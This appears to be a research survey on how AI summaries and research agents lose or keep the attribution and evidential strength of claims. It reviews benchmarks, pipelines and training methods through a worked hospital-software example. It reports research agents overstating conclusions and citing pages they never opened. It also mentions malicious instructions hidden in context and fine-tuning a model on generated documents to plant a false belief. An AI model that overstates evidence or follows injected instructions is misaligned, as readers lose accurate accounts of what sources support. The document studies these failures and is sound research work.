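Some researchers rate the cited pages instead. *SourceBench* (2026) applies eight measures of quality to 3,996 sources cited in answers to 100 questions. By design, it leaves rating the text of the answers to other benchmarks. The researchers used human labels on a set of pages to design an automatic evaluator.

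Page quality and support have to be measured separately because, in the study of 55,393 searches, a source's quality was largely independent of how accurately the overview reported it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, also scored both. It used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation to test how credible four chat assistants' sources were and whether those sources backed their answers.

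A grade can be lost without lowering either score. If a respected newspaper published the hospital article, the page would earn a high quality score and the flat 30% would pass a lenient support check, but neither score would reflect that the number came from the company selling the product. A page rating, like a newspaper rating, is a single rating for all five claims.

Answers can also cite strong and weak pages without showing the difference. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), a Common Sense report found that Google's AI search treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. The search also gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence. Checking whether each page supports the sentence that cites it would not detect these problems.

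### Appeals to authority without a source

Counting phrases such as "according to" or "research shows" to detect lost attribution would reward models for sounding well sourced. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 chatbot answers from two public collections of conversations. They found language that appeals to research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%.

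Their detector for such language was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small check. Correcting for its false alarms lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1, and they consider any ratio between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 plausible. The collections may also have lost links that users saw. In the records from Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or source attached. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, though only a large number of missing links could explain all of it.

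In the data, the presence of an appeal to authority was almost unrelated to the presence of a link (a correlation of 0.03). For the hospital summary, "experts say the software cuts waits by 30%" would be worse than no attribution, because it replaces a source with a stake in the claim with one that sounds independent. A grade check therefore has to compare the speaker credited in the summary with the one in the article.

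### SmoothScore

Yes-or-no checks also struggle when a conclusion draws on many documents. Each citation may support part of it while the conclusion as a whole is too strong. Singha Roy and colleagues call this *smoothing* and measure it on a five-point scale with a method called SmoothScore. Suppose a research report on hospital software cites the hospital article and concludes that "the software reduces missed appointments in hospitals". SmoothScore would process that conclusion in five steps:

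1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, with their hedges and limits.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for supporting evidence. A sceptical one searches for exceptions, limits and contrary results, and here it would find "small study" and "may".
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as the size of the effect or the type of clinic, and merges duplicates.
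4. A model assigns each piece of evidence to an aspect, whichever side it supports, so that the judge can compare findings on the same point.
5. A judge scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it fit the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
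| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The example would probably score at least 3, because the evidence supports only "may reduce", and only in one small study. This score comes closer to checking the grade than a yes-or-no test does, and it also covers overgeneralisation. The certainty-distortion measure described earlier compares a rewrite with one original, while SmoothScore compares a conclusion with everything the report cites.

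Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. They kept only questions that require an answer to combine many sources. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used web search. The ranges below cover the four datasets:

| System | Mean score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
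|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions. One typical fault was combining separate findings. For example, one report claimed that three ways of making a model cheaper to run would work together, although no cited study had tried all three at once. Another concluded that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduced in the cited studies.

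The wording of the question also affected whether agents kept qualifications. When users asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to drop qualifications to justify their choice. A hospital manager who asks "Should we buy this software?" may get an overstated answer for the same reason.

Gemini wrote the longest reports and cited 31 to 49 documents in each, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol. But among reports by the same system, the number of cited documents had almost no relationship with the score, so something about Gemini other than how many documents it cited may explain its result.

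### How far to trust the scores

Models carry out every step of SmoothScore, with GPT-5 mini doing the first four and GPT-5 acting as the judge. To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them, Annotator 1, nearly as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time.

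The agreement is weaker for the conclusions that matter most. Of those GPT-5 scored 3 or more, Annotator 1 did the same for only 62%. Other models made poorer judges, as their average scores for three systems show:

| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research | Same score as Annotator 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 | – |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 | 27% |
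| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 | 19% |

GPT-5 gave higher scores than the human did to Luna, which comes from the same company as GPT-5, and lower scores to the other two systems. Favouritism can't explain the ranking, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also put Luna first and Gemini Deep Research last. The size of the gap between those two is less certain, since Annotator 1 put them 0.75 points apart and the three model judges put them 1.33 to 1.54 apart. The order of the three systems is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

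SmoothScore also can't detect attribution loss, because its first step removes the speaker. The judge would still see the quotation from the article, including Medisort's name, and might mark down a report that states the 30% figure as fact. But it would then also mark down a report that credits the figure to Medisort.

### Citing a page without reading it

A page can also support a statement that the model didn't take from it. *Faithfulness* here means whether the model relied on the passage it cites, though Sheth and colleagues, among others, use the word for what this section calls support. For example, a model might have learned of a 41-day wait in training and added the hospital article as a citation afterwards. A support check would pass the citation. To test faithfulness, a developer could change the figure in a copy of the article to 51 days and ask again. If the model still answers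 41, it wasn't relying on the article.

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a privacy study of invented companies. Language models gave quotations with their answers and were right in 49% to 73% of resolved cases, compared with 93% for a system that derived its certified answers from the evidence.

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt may well contain the fact the model needs, so the citation can still be faithful and supported. But if the excerpt leaves out the clause "which sells the software", the model can't tell readers about Medisort's commercial interest.

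Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading more would help. They had both models write their ResearcherBench reports again under different conditions, and measured the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| Condition | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
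| Full text and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped somewhat, but together they cut the share by more than half. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so the models didn't get better scores by writing less. In the examples that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, the model often kept the main conclusion and added the missing limits.

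## Can a system keep the grade attached without retraining the model?

Better instructions and fuller sources reduce overstatement, but the model still has to keep track of who made each claim and how they hedged it while it writes. A developer can instead store the grades outside the model and use ordinary software to carry them from the article to the summary. The software can guarantee that every sentence in the summary links to a record of its source, but not that the sentence accurately reflects the record.

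### Claim C in five steps

The basic design is to extract the claims, store them with their grades, select the ones worth reporting, write the summary from those, and check each sentence against its record. Claim C, Medisort's 30%, can lose its grade at every step:

| Step | What should happen | How the grade can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model copies the sentence and identifies Medisort as the speaker and seller | It extracts only "the software cuts waits by 30%" |
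| Store | A program saves the claim, its location and its grade | The database has no field for the speaker's interest |
| Select | The claim and its record go to the writing model together | Only the claim goes through |
| Write | The model writes "Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%" | It shortens this to "the software cuts waits by 30%" |
| Check | A model judge compares the sentence with the record and rejects it if the speaker, interest or certainty has changed | The judge checks only that the 30% is in the article |

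The last step needs more than a search for the company's name, because a sentence like "Medisort's software cuts waits by 30%" contains the name but presents the figure as fact. A program could avoid this by inserting a fixed phrase, such as "Medisort, which sells the software, says", but a summary full of them would read badly.

### CAMS

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tested much of this design with CAMS, a system that summarises several documents at once. A model first splits each document into short claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and copies the words in the document that support it. Models often miscount positions in a text, so a program finds the copied words and records where they start and end, counted in *tokens* (words or parts of words). CAMS drops a claim if the program can't find a close match, which happened to 3% of claims.

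CAMS then clusters claims that mean the same thing, even across documents. To be paired, two claims must be similar and entail each other. The entailment check raised the share of correct pairings from 71% to 90%. Another model looks for claims that contradict each other, and CAMS is set up to report both sides.

The selector favours clusters that appear in several documents and that their own quotations support. To avoid repetition, it lowers a cluster's score if the summary already covers something similar:

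adjusted score = score − 0.5 × similarity to the closest cluster already chosen

The writing model receives only the selected claims and must end every sentence with the labels of the clusters it used. A program converts the labels into locations in the documents. CAMS then checks whether the cited words support the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. If a sentence fails, CAMS tries to repair it up to twice and deletes it if the repairs fail.

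Guan calls the link between sentence and source an invariant, because it holds even when the models make mistakes. Whether the cited words support the sentence still depends on the models. The table compares CAMS with a single prompt for a cited summary and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects passages before writing. All three used the same language model.

| Measure | Single request | Attribute First | CAMS |
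|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their sentence (automatic check) | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Claims fully supported (human check) | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Length of cited text per claim | 95 tokens | 34 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Conflicts between sources reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Time to produce a summary | 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 75 seconds |
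| Relative cost | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

Most of these results come from a collection of 5,622 groups of news articles. The human checks cover 255 claims per system, and the conflicts come from a separate set of 245 stories. CAMS was also better at citing several documents for one fact. When at least two documents supported a fact, it found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. Without clustering, it found only 31%.

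In one of Guan's examples, a drug company recalled a medicine and said the impurity in it came from an outside supplier, but investigators from the US drug regulator traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The single-request summary mentioned only "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier". It left out the regulator's finding and did not make clear that the explanation came from the company. CAMS flagged the two accounts as contradictory.

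CAMS doesn't store grades, however. Its published records contain the claim, its location and its cluster, but no fields for the speaker, their interest or how they know. A reader can follow the link from an unqualified "30%" to Medisort's sentence, but the system doesn't require the summary to mention Medisort.

### An official figure and a vendor's figure in one cluster

Suppose CAMS summarises the hospital article together with a ministry press release that says the software has cut waits by 30%. If the extracted claims leave out the speakers, they are identical and CAMS merges them. The selector then ranks the claim higher because it appears in two documents. The writing model, which receives only the claim, would probably write "the software cuts waits by 30%" and cite both documents. If the ministry was repeating Medisort's number, both citations would trace back to Medisort.

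If the extracted claims keep the speakers, "Medisort says waits fell by 30%" and "the ministry says waits fell by 30%" don't entail each other. CAMS would keep them apart, which protects the grades, but it would not register that the two figures agree.

A better rule would ignore the speakers when comparing claims but keep a separate record for each speaker inside the cluster. The selector could then count independent origins instead of documents, and the writing model would see who said what. The system shouldn't average the grades, because if the ministry did its own count, Medisort's agreement doesn't make that figure weaker.

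If the ministry had measured a cut of only 5%, CAMS should flag a contradiction and report both figures. In Guan's tests, the contradiction model caught 65% of real contradictions. When it misses one, the summary may present the two figures as unrelated facts or include only one of them.

### Letting fixed rules assign the status

A system can also store a verdict on each claim. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a tool for reviewing research papers that gives every claim one of four statuses:

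- *Supported*: the evidence is sufficient.
- *Flawed*: the evidence shows an error that no reasonable explanation would fix.
- *Questioned*: there is a specific doubt that the authors might be able to resolve.
- *Unverified*: there is too little evidence to decide.

Models gather the evidence from related papers, derivations and the authors' code, and judge whether each check gives enough support. A program then applies the rules. If *m* checks apply to a claim and *n* of them find enough support, the standard setting allows "Supported" only when:

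n ≥ 2m/3, with 2m/3 rounded up

With four checks, at least three must succeed. The claim must also have no unresolved contradiction and must not go further than its evidence.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the program was better than a model at this last step, giving both the same claims, evidence and rules. The model marked 12.4% of the flawed or questionable claims as "Supported", compared with 6.8% for the program. But the model recognised slightly more of the well-supported claims, 80.9% compared with 77.6%, so the program might just have been stricter. With a looser setting that required only one successful check, the program beat the model on both measures, recognising 84.7% of well-supported claims and wrongly passing 10.4% of the others.

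Like CalBrief's grades, FactReview's depend on having suitable rules, and also on models that judge the individual checks correctly.

Under rules like these, claim C would be "Unverified", because the article's only support for it is Medisort's own statement. The insider's remark and the 2 million figure would also be "Unverified", but for different reasons. FactReview adds a note about what is missing, which a hospital manager would need more than the label.

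### The Knowledge Layer Model

In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a standard record to accompany every AI answer. It links each claim to its evidence and records support and contradiction separately. If the system couldn't measure a value, the record must leave it blank and give a reason, instead of entering zero. For the hospital article, this rule would stop a system from turning "funder not named" into "no conflict of interest".

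The specification also has rules that turn scores for evidence, agreement, freshness and confidence into labels such as "contested", "outdated" and "probable". The rules have no separate input for what a source stands to gain, so a system could record who sells the software and still ignore that information when choosing the label.

Ozturk and Aydiner work for the company that develops the main system built on the specification, and they report several failures in it:

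- **Word overlap.** One score measured support by how many words a claim shared with its evidence. It gave contradicted claims an average of 0.89 and supported ones 0.78. "Waits fell by 3%" shares nearly every word with "waits fell by 30%".
- **Contradictions.** A separate detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. On real answers, its main version caught 33 of 59 that contained invented material and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 good ones.
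- **Lost evidence.** In 118 of 221 cases, the system selected a passage containing the answer but cut that text before the model could read it. A repair kept the text in all 221.
- **Blank fields.** One real record passed only one of six checks. Three failed and two could not be measured. The record had four blanks without reasons, which breaks the specification's own rule.

The lost evidence matters most for this design. A record could show that the system selected Medisort's sentence, with its clause about selling the software, even though it never reached the model. The record should therefore store the text that the model received.

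The specification is mostly untested. Ozturk and Aydiner describe how people should judge whether the linked evidence supports the claims, but they haven't run that evaluation.

### Links to phrases and measures of influence

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets readers check a single phrase instead of a whole sentence. The reader highlights part of an answer, and the system rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the software". The system then prompts a model to find the supporting passage in the source.

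For summaries written without citations, this cut the text a reader had to check from about 1,680 content words to 32. But an automatic check found support for only 62.5% of the highlighted facts in the shorter text, compared with 82.2% in the full documents. When the researchers checked 20 summaries themselves, using facts rewritten to stand alone, the share fell from 91.5% with the full documents to 39% with the shorter text. The selected words often left out the wider subject, such as that a list of "issues" concerned a Supreme Court nominee.

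Short links can also hide a grade when they work as intended, because they are meant to show only the words needed to support the highlighted phrase. If a summary states the 30% as fact, the shortest match is "it cuts waits by 30%", which leaves out Medisort and its interest in the claim. For evidential grades, the link should include the words that identify the source, even if the reader didn't ask about them. For claim C, that means showing the whole sentence, which is only eleven words long.

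These links show which words match a statement, but not whether the model relied on them. *ContextCite*, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, estimates that influence. It removes random sets of sentences from the prompt and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then gives each sentence a score so that:

log-odds of the answer ≈ constant + scores of the sentences left in

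As an invented example, a model might recommend buying the software with a probability of 80%, and Medisort's sentence might have a score of 2. Removing the sentence would lower the log-odds from about 1.39 to −0.61, a probability of about 35%. This would show the manager that the advice relies heavily on the seller's claim.

ContextCite needed only 32 such tests for one text of 98 sentences. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a text, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence on the model's answer more than 95% of the time. Most experiments used small open models. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which a commercial service may not provide.

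A high score doesn't mean a sentence should have had that much influence. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the method on single words, so a developer could use it to test the effect of the clause "which sells the software". If removing that clause hardly changed the recommendation, the model was probably ignoring Medisort's interest.

### Costs, errors and longer summaries

CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single request, mostly because it has to extract claims from every document. It takes 65 seconds longer to produce a summary but saves a person 22 seconds per claim checked:

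65 / (31 − 9) ≈ 3

It therefore saves time overall if somebody checks at least three claims. A hospital deciding on a contract might check that many, but someone skimming the news probably wouldn't.

Errors in the first step carry forward. In Guan's tests, 94% of claims matched their own quotation after filtering, 12% had a wrong detail added when the model rewrote them to stand alone, and 4% of quotations led to the wrong place in the document. If these errors were independent, the share of claims without any of them would be:

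0.94 × 0.88 × 0.96 ≈ 0.79

Later checks can remove some faulty claims, but they can't recover a claim the extractor missed. Recording speakers and their interests as well would add more errors, since models often miss the text that explains why a source is in a story.

Attributions also take up space. This version of the hospital summary keeps the grades of three claims:

> Hospital patients wait 41 days on average, according to health ministry figures. Medisort, which sells the ministry's software, says it cuts waits by 30%. One unnamed person says the ministry will cancel the contract.

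The revised summary has 34 words, one fewer than the original, which covered all five claims without their grades. Adding the small study and the unsourced figure of 2 million would make it longer than the 55-word article. When space is short, the system should drop whole claims rather than the words that show how well each claim is supported. Longer articles leave more room because they contain more that a summary can omit.

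A less demanding design selects whole sentences and has a model paraphrase them. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 test of this design with GPT-3.5. On three kinds of documents, people found full support for more of the resulting sentences than when the model summarised everything directly. The comparison was biased towards the new method, because the software looked for support in an extract of about five sentences and showed people three of them. A developer would still have to check that the paraphrase keeps the attributions.

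### Do readers use the links and labels well?

Readers may prefer answers that are harder to check. B and colleagues quote a study by Worledge and others that compared tools ranging from search engines to language models. People rated answers from tools nearer the language-model end as up to 200% more useful, but up to 50% fewer sentences had proper citations, and checking took up to three times as long.

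Guan's timing study suggests that precise links make checking faster. But the three annotators saw only the cited words and couldn't open the rest of the article. If a link had left out "which sells the software", they could have confirmed the 30% in a few seconds without learning that the company behind the figure sells the software.

FactReview's study was closer to real work. Ten master's and PhD students reviewed 36 papers, alone or with a report from FactReview or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

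| Help | Known problems found per paper | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 96 minutes |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 34 minutes |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 25 minutes |

The reports clearly helped reviewers find real problems, but the study didn't measure how often reviewers repeated a mistake from the report, which is the main danger if people trust the labels too much. In a separate test, participants checked the evidence for findings that FactReview had made and human reviewers hadn't. They accepted 84.6% of them, so a reviewer who skipped that check would have passed on some findings that didn't hold up.

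Researchers could measure over-trust directly by giving hospital managers the same answer with correct grades, wrong grades or no grades, and letting them open the article. If managers given wrong grades made worse decisions than those given none, they would be relying on the grades in place of their own judgement.

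## Can training teach models to act on source labels?

A stored grade helps only if the model acts on it, and models often don't. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' ratings of news outlets matched outside ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), and that the models followed their own ratings only moderately when they changed their answers (0.46). Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable outlets.

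A label can make up for poor ratings only if the model uses it. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can teach models to follow simple labels, and that a model can learn to absorb less from a source that was wrong before. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a model on grades of the evidence for individual claims.

### Fine-tuning on passages marked with credibility

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use labels of high, medium or low credibility attached to retrieved text. They call this *credibility-aware generation*. They built about 15,000 training examples from existing collections, mostly questions with known answers:

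1. They divided the retrieved text so that some labels covered a whole document and others a single sentence.
2. A search program scored how well each piece matched the question, and they converted the scores into the three levels.
3. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that drew on both the content and the labels.
4. They replaced the original answer with this explanation and fine-tuned small models to produce it.

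The fine-tuned model has to work out which document to rely on because it is given only the question and the labelled text, whereas GPT-3.5 already had the answer.

The training labels measured only relevance. For some of the tests, Pan and colleagues also took account of a document's age and its source. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the label was:

label = min(max(relevance − age / time limit, 1), source reliability)

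with age / time limit rounded down. Suppose a ministry page scores 3 for both relevance and reliability but is four months old, and information on the topic stays current for three months. Its label is min(max(3 − 1, 1), 3) = 2, or medium.

This table shows the share of correct answers on two of the seven test sets. In the news questions, 75% of the articles were fakes written by language models, and every fake had a low source rating.

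| Model | Labels shown? | Questions that combine documents | News questions with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 18% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned without labels | Yes | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with labels | Yes | 58% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 27% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with labels | Yes | 54% | 61% |

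Labels without fine-tuning helped little and sometimes did harm, while models fine-tuned with labels did much better. The fine-tuned models also used labels based on age and source reliability, which they had never seen in training, so they had apparently learned a general habit of preferring text marked as credible.

Some of the improvement may come from the explanations, since the model fine-tuned without labels learned from the original answers and so lacked both labels and explanations. ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, answered 41% of the news questions correctly when it saw the labels and 45% when the prompt also told it to reason about each document's credibility. That is about as well as the fine-tuned Llama did. All these models are now old, and a model that reasons well may need less training to follow a label.

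### When the label is wrong

A model trained to follow source labels depends on whoever supplies them to label accurately. Pan and colleagues replaced the search program's labels with ideal ones, which marked the supporting passages as high and everything else as low. The fine-tuned Llama 7B model's accuracy rose by an average of 14 points over three test sets, and from 34% to 63% on the hardest. Ordinary labelling errors therefore lower accuracy considerably, although the ideal labels also showed the model where the answer was.

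Relevance labels for vendor claims could easily be wrong in the vendor's favour. If a hospital manager asks whether Medisort's software cuts waits, claim C matches the question better than any other sentence in the article, so the search program would probably label it "high". Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that relevance swayed models too much, and training a model to treat relevance as credibility could make this worse. A low source rating for Medisort would bring the label down, but "low" alone doesn't distinguish text that is old from text that is off the subject or written by someone with a product to sell.

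Deleting everything marked low is a risky alternative. When Pan and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT instead of showing it the labels, its accuracy rose from 67% to 77% on questions about recent events but fell from 41% to 29% on the news questions with fakes.

Newer work tries to produce better labels or make models harder to mislead. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other documents, so nobody has to label it by hand. This should give a lone page of nonsense low credibility. But copies of a single news agency story would agree with one another, so they could get high credibility.

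The fine-tuning by Schuster and colleagues deals with repeated text more directly. It starts with two copies of the same model and trains only one of them, to reduce this error:

error = 0.2 × difference without repetition + 0.8 × difference with repetition

The method trains a copy of the model to give the same answer that an untouched copy gives when no table is repeated. Matching that answer on the version without repetition preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and matching it on the version with repetition teaches the model to ignore the repeated table. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, but the trained model also resisted repetition from social media users when the rival source was a government agency. The method keeps whatever preferences the model started with, so a model that trusted companies too much would continue to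 do so.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reward-based training to teach a model to judge other AI agents by their record. The model first reads only their past answers and summarises how reliable each agent has been. It then sees the new question, the agents' answers to it and its own summary. Hiding the new question during the first step stops the model from taking shortcuts. A similar method might help a model judge claims from a company whose earlier figures somebody has checked, but the hospital article gives no history for Medisort or the insider.

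### Remembering where a fact came from

The methods above work on text in the prompt. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) instead tried to attach sources to what a model learns in pre-training.

In one study, researchers generated 100,000 short documents with facts about fictional people, such as where each person studied, and gave every document an ID. They continued pre-training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents. Then they fine-tuned it on half of the documents to answer questions and cite the right ID, and tested it on facts from the other half.

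The position of the ID made a large difference. The model cited poorly when each document had one ID at its start or end. With the ID after every sentence, it answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of ID was right for 47% of those answers. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that placing the ID at the end teaches the model to link the ID to the whole document, while a question concerns only one fact. Repeating the ID made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single ID at the end did work reasonably well if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it.

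This training teaches a model to recall where a claim came from but not how much to trust it, because nothing in the training distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones. A model could correctly trace the 30% figure to Medisort's brochure and still state it as fact. Recall could still help with grading if a program used the ID the model cited to look up a stored grade.

Later work has also focused on recall. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) adds generated text that teaches a model to connect facts with their sources across documents, and measures whether the model's answers and citations are correct. One version needed 1.47 billion extra tokens. *DebugLM* (2026) trains models to name the dataset behind an answer, which is less specific than naming the document.

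### Web addresses during pre-training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pre-training. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

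The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

The model may have learned only what kind of text usually follows each address, and trivia sites contain many correct answers to short questions, so the result doesn't show that it learned to trust the trivia site. Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, and the model's average score was just as high. The training benefit therefore came from labels that indicated which documents belonged together, and didn't require the model to recognise a respected name.

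That result doesn't rule out learned trust, since a model could infer from the texts that one random string marks useful documents. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, along with the simpler explanation that grouping helps a model organise what it reads. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a model on contradictory claims under different addresses and then ask about them without showing any address. The model probably couldn't name the source in its answer, because it wouldn't have been trained to predict addresses.

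Researchers have since compared web addresses with other kinds of labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tests topics and a quality score from 0 to 5. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that a detailed quality score speeds up training about as much as an address does. With either label, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched a standard model trained on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and using both detailed labels together brought no further improvement.

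The score in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* measures how educational a page is, not how well its claims are supported, so a clear, informative brochure from Medisort could score well. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle sources, suggests that more capable models trained with such information could learn to weigh sources. That is plausible, but the models trained this way so far have been small.

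### Learning to rely on a tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that training can teach a model which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In stage one, the model saw definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them. The aliases were random strings, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fit the person it named. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, an answer might be that xyz was a queen. When a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers fit someone else. The definitions and the questions were separate training examples, so the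 model had to connect them itself.

Stage two trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the same two tags, but not on questions or answers about them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though the definitions with the unreliable tag were now equally correct. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

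Plain memorisation can't explain this. The new aliases didn't appear in stage one, so the model had no earlier answers about them to remember. It also learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, yet it made more use of one kind, and only the tag distinguished them.

Another test varied how reliable the tags were in stage one. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. Their effect grew as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model relied more on a false definition with the usually reliable tag than on a true one with the usually unreliable tag. Similarly, a model that learned that ministries are usually right might absorb a ministry's rare mistake more readily than an insider's accurate correction.

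When asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. In that test, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source more clearly than to trust the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model again did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

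### Trust without a memory of the source

The tagged definitions changed how much the model relied on a statement, but apparently not whether it could identify the statement's source. With the standard word order, linear probes on the model's activations couldn't identify which tag a definition had carried. Such a model might rely less on Medisort's 30% without being able to tell the manager why. The model trained by Khalifa and colleagues can name a source but wasn't trained to rely less on unreliable ones, so a useful model would need both kinds of training.

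The two methods could be hard to combine because they seem to work best with the label in different positions. Khalifa and colleagues got the best citations with an ID after each sentence. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a tag at the end had a weaker effect on ordinary questions and none when they asked for the name directly. This matters for news, where the source often comes last, as in claim A: "The average hospital wait is 41 days, according to health ministry figures." The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the conflict over position may not appear in a system designed to do both.

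Warning the model after training may not work either. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents consistent with a false fact, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. This only slightly reduced how often it gave the false answer, although belief in blatantly false facts was less robust. If a model has learned Medisort's figure from thousands of web pages, a general instruction to be sceptical may do little.

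### From labelled documents to labelled claims

The hospital article needs a label for each claim. Some existing methods can label units smaller than a document, but their labels record something other than the strength of the evidence. The closest format is in *GenProve* (2026), which trains a model to link each sentence of its answer to sentences in the source documents and to state how they are related. The table shows what each method would need for the hospital article:

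| Method | What one label covers | What it records | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A document or sentence | Mainly relevance | Label each claim by its evidence and include the reason, such as "seller's own figure" |
| Khalifa and colleagues | A document, even if the ID follows every sentence | Which document it is | Identify the original speaker and train on speakers of differing reliability |
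| Gao and colleagues | A document | Its website | Put a source line before each claim |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | A single statement | Which of two sources made it | Use real articles and record interest and basis as well as the speaker |
| *GenProve* | A sentence of the answer | The source sentences and their relation to it | Add who made the claim, how they know and what they gain |

Pan and colleagues' method would need different training examples as well as better labels. In the current examples, a question about a birthplace has one right answer, so the model can ignore every document that gives another. But a summary of the hospital article may need to include Medisort's figure and say that the evidence for it is weak. The training answers would have to demonstrate this, and rewarding suitable wording might reinforce it.

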